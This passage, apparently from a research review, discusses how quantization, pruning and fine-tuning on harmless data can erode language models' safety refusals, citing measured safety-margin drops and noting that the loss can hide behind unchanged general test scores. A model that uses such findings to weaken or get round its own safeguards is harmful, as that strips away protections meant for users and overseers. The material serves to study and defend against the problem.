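For example, a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 4 gigabytes, as does a model with 2 billion at 16 bits. In the invented-biography experiments, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at full precision and 0.7 after rounding to 4 bits. At those rates, the larger model would hold about 5.6 billion bits of knowledge and the smaller one about 4 billion. The larger model also trained with four times as many parameters, so it had a better chance of learning rare rules and broad concepts before it was rounded.

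A model's refusals may still be fragile. Earlier work found that refusals hold up when a model's parameters are shifted within a certain distance, then collapse abruptly. Bach and colleagues built on this by measuring how far they could shift the parameters in random directions before a model stopped refusing. On their scale, where higher scores mean a wider safety margin, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.5 after its safety training. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless instructions cut this to 57.0, and cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.7 to 52.8.

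Rounding also shifts every parameter slightly, so a model a company has already fine-tuned may withstand less rounding than the original. This is only an analogy, because rounding errors are not random shifts. Low precision alone does not prevent a model from refusing, since the model Xie and colleagues froze at reduced precision still learned to refuse.

Ji and colleagues cite 2024 work by Boyi Wei and others, who found that the parts of a model essential to its safety are distinct from the parts that make it useful. A pruning method that keeps the parameters most important for performance on ordinary text could therefore remove those that matter mainly for refusing harmful requests. The model's general test scores would hardly change, so developers would have to repeat their safety tests after pruning to notice the loss.

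These risks also affect comparisons between small and large models. In Pal's jailbreak study, for example, some of the small models' failures may come from rounding rather than their size.

Compressed models and models that were small from the start may also need different remedies. If compression has only weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing, a few safety examples might restore it, as they did after fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' work. The same examples would do less for a model trained small if it never learned to recognize that kind of harm.
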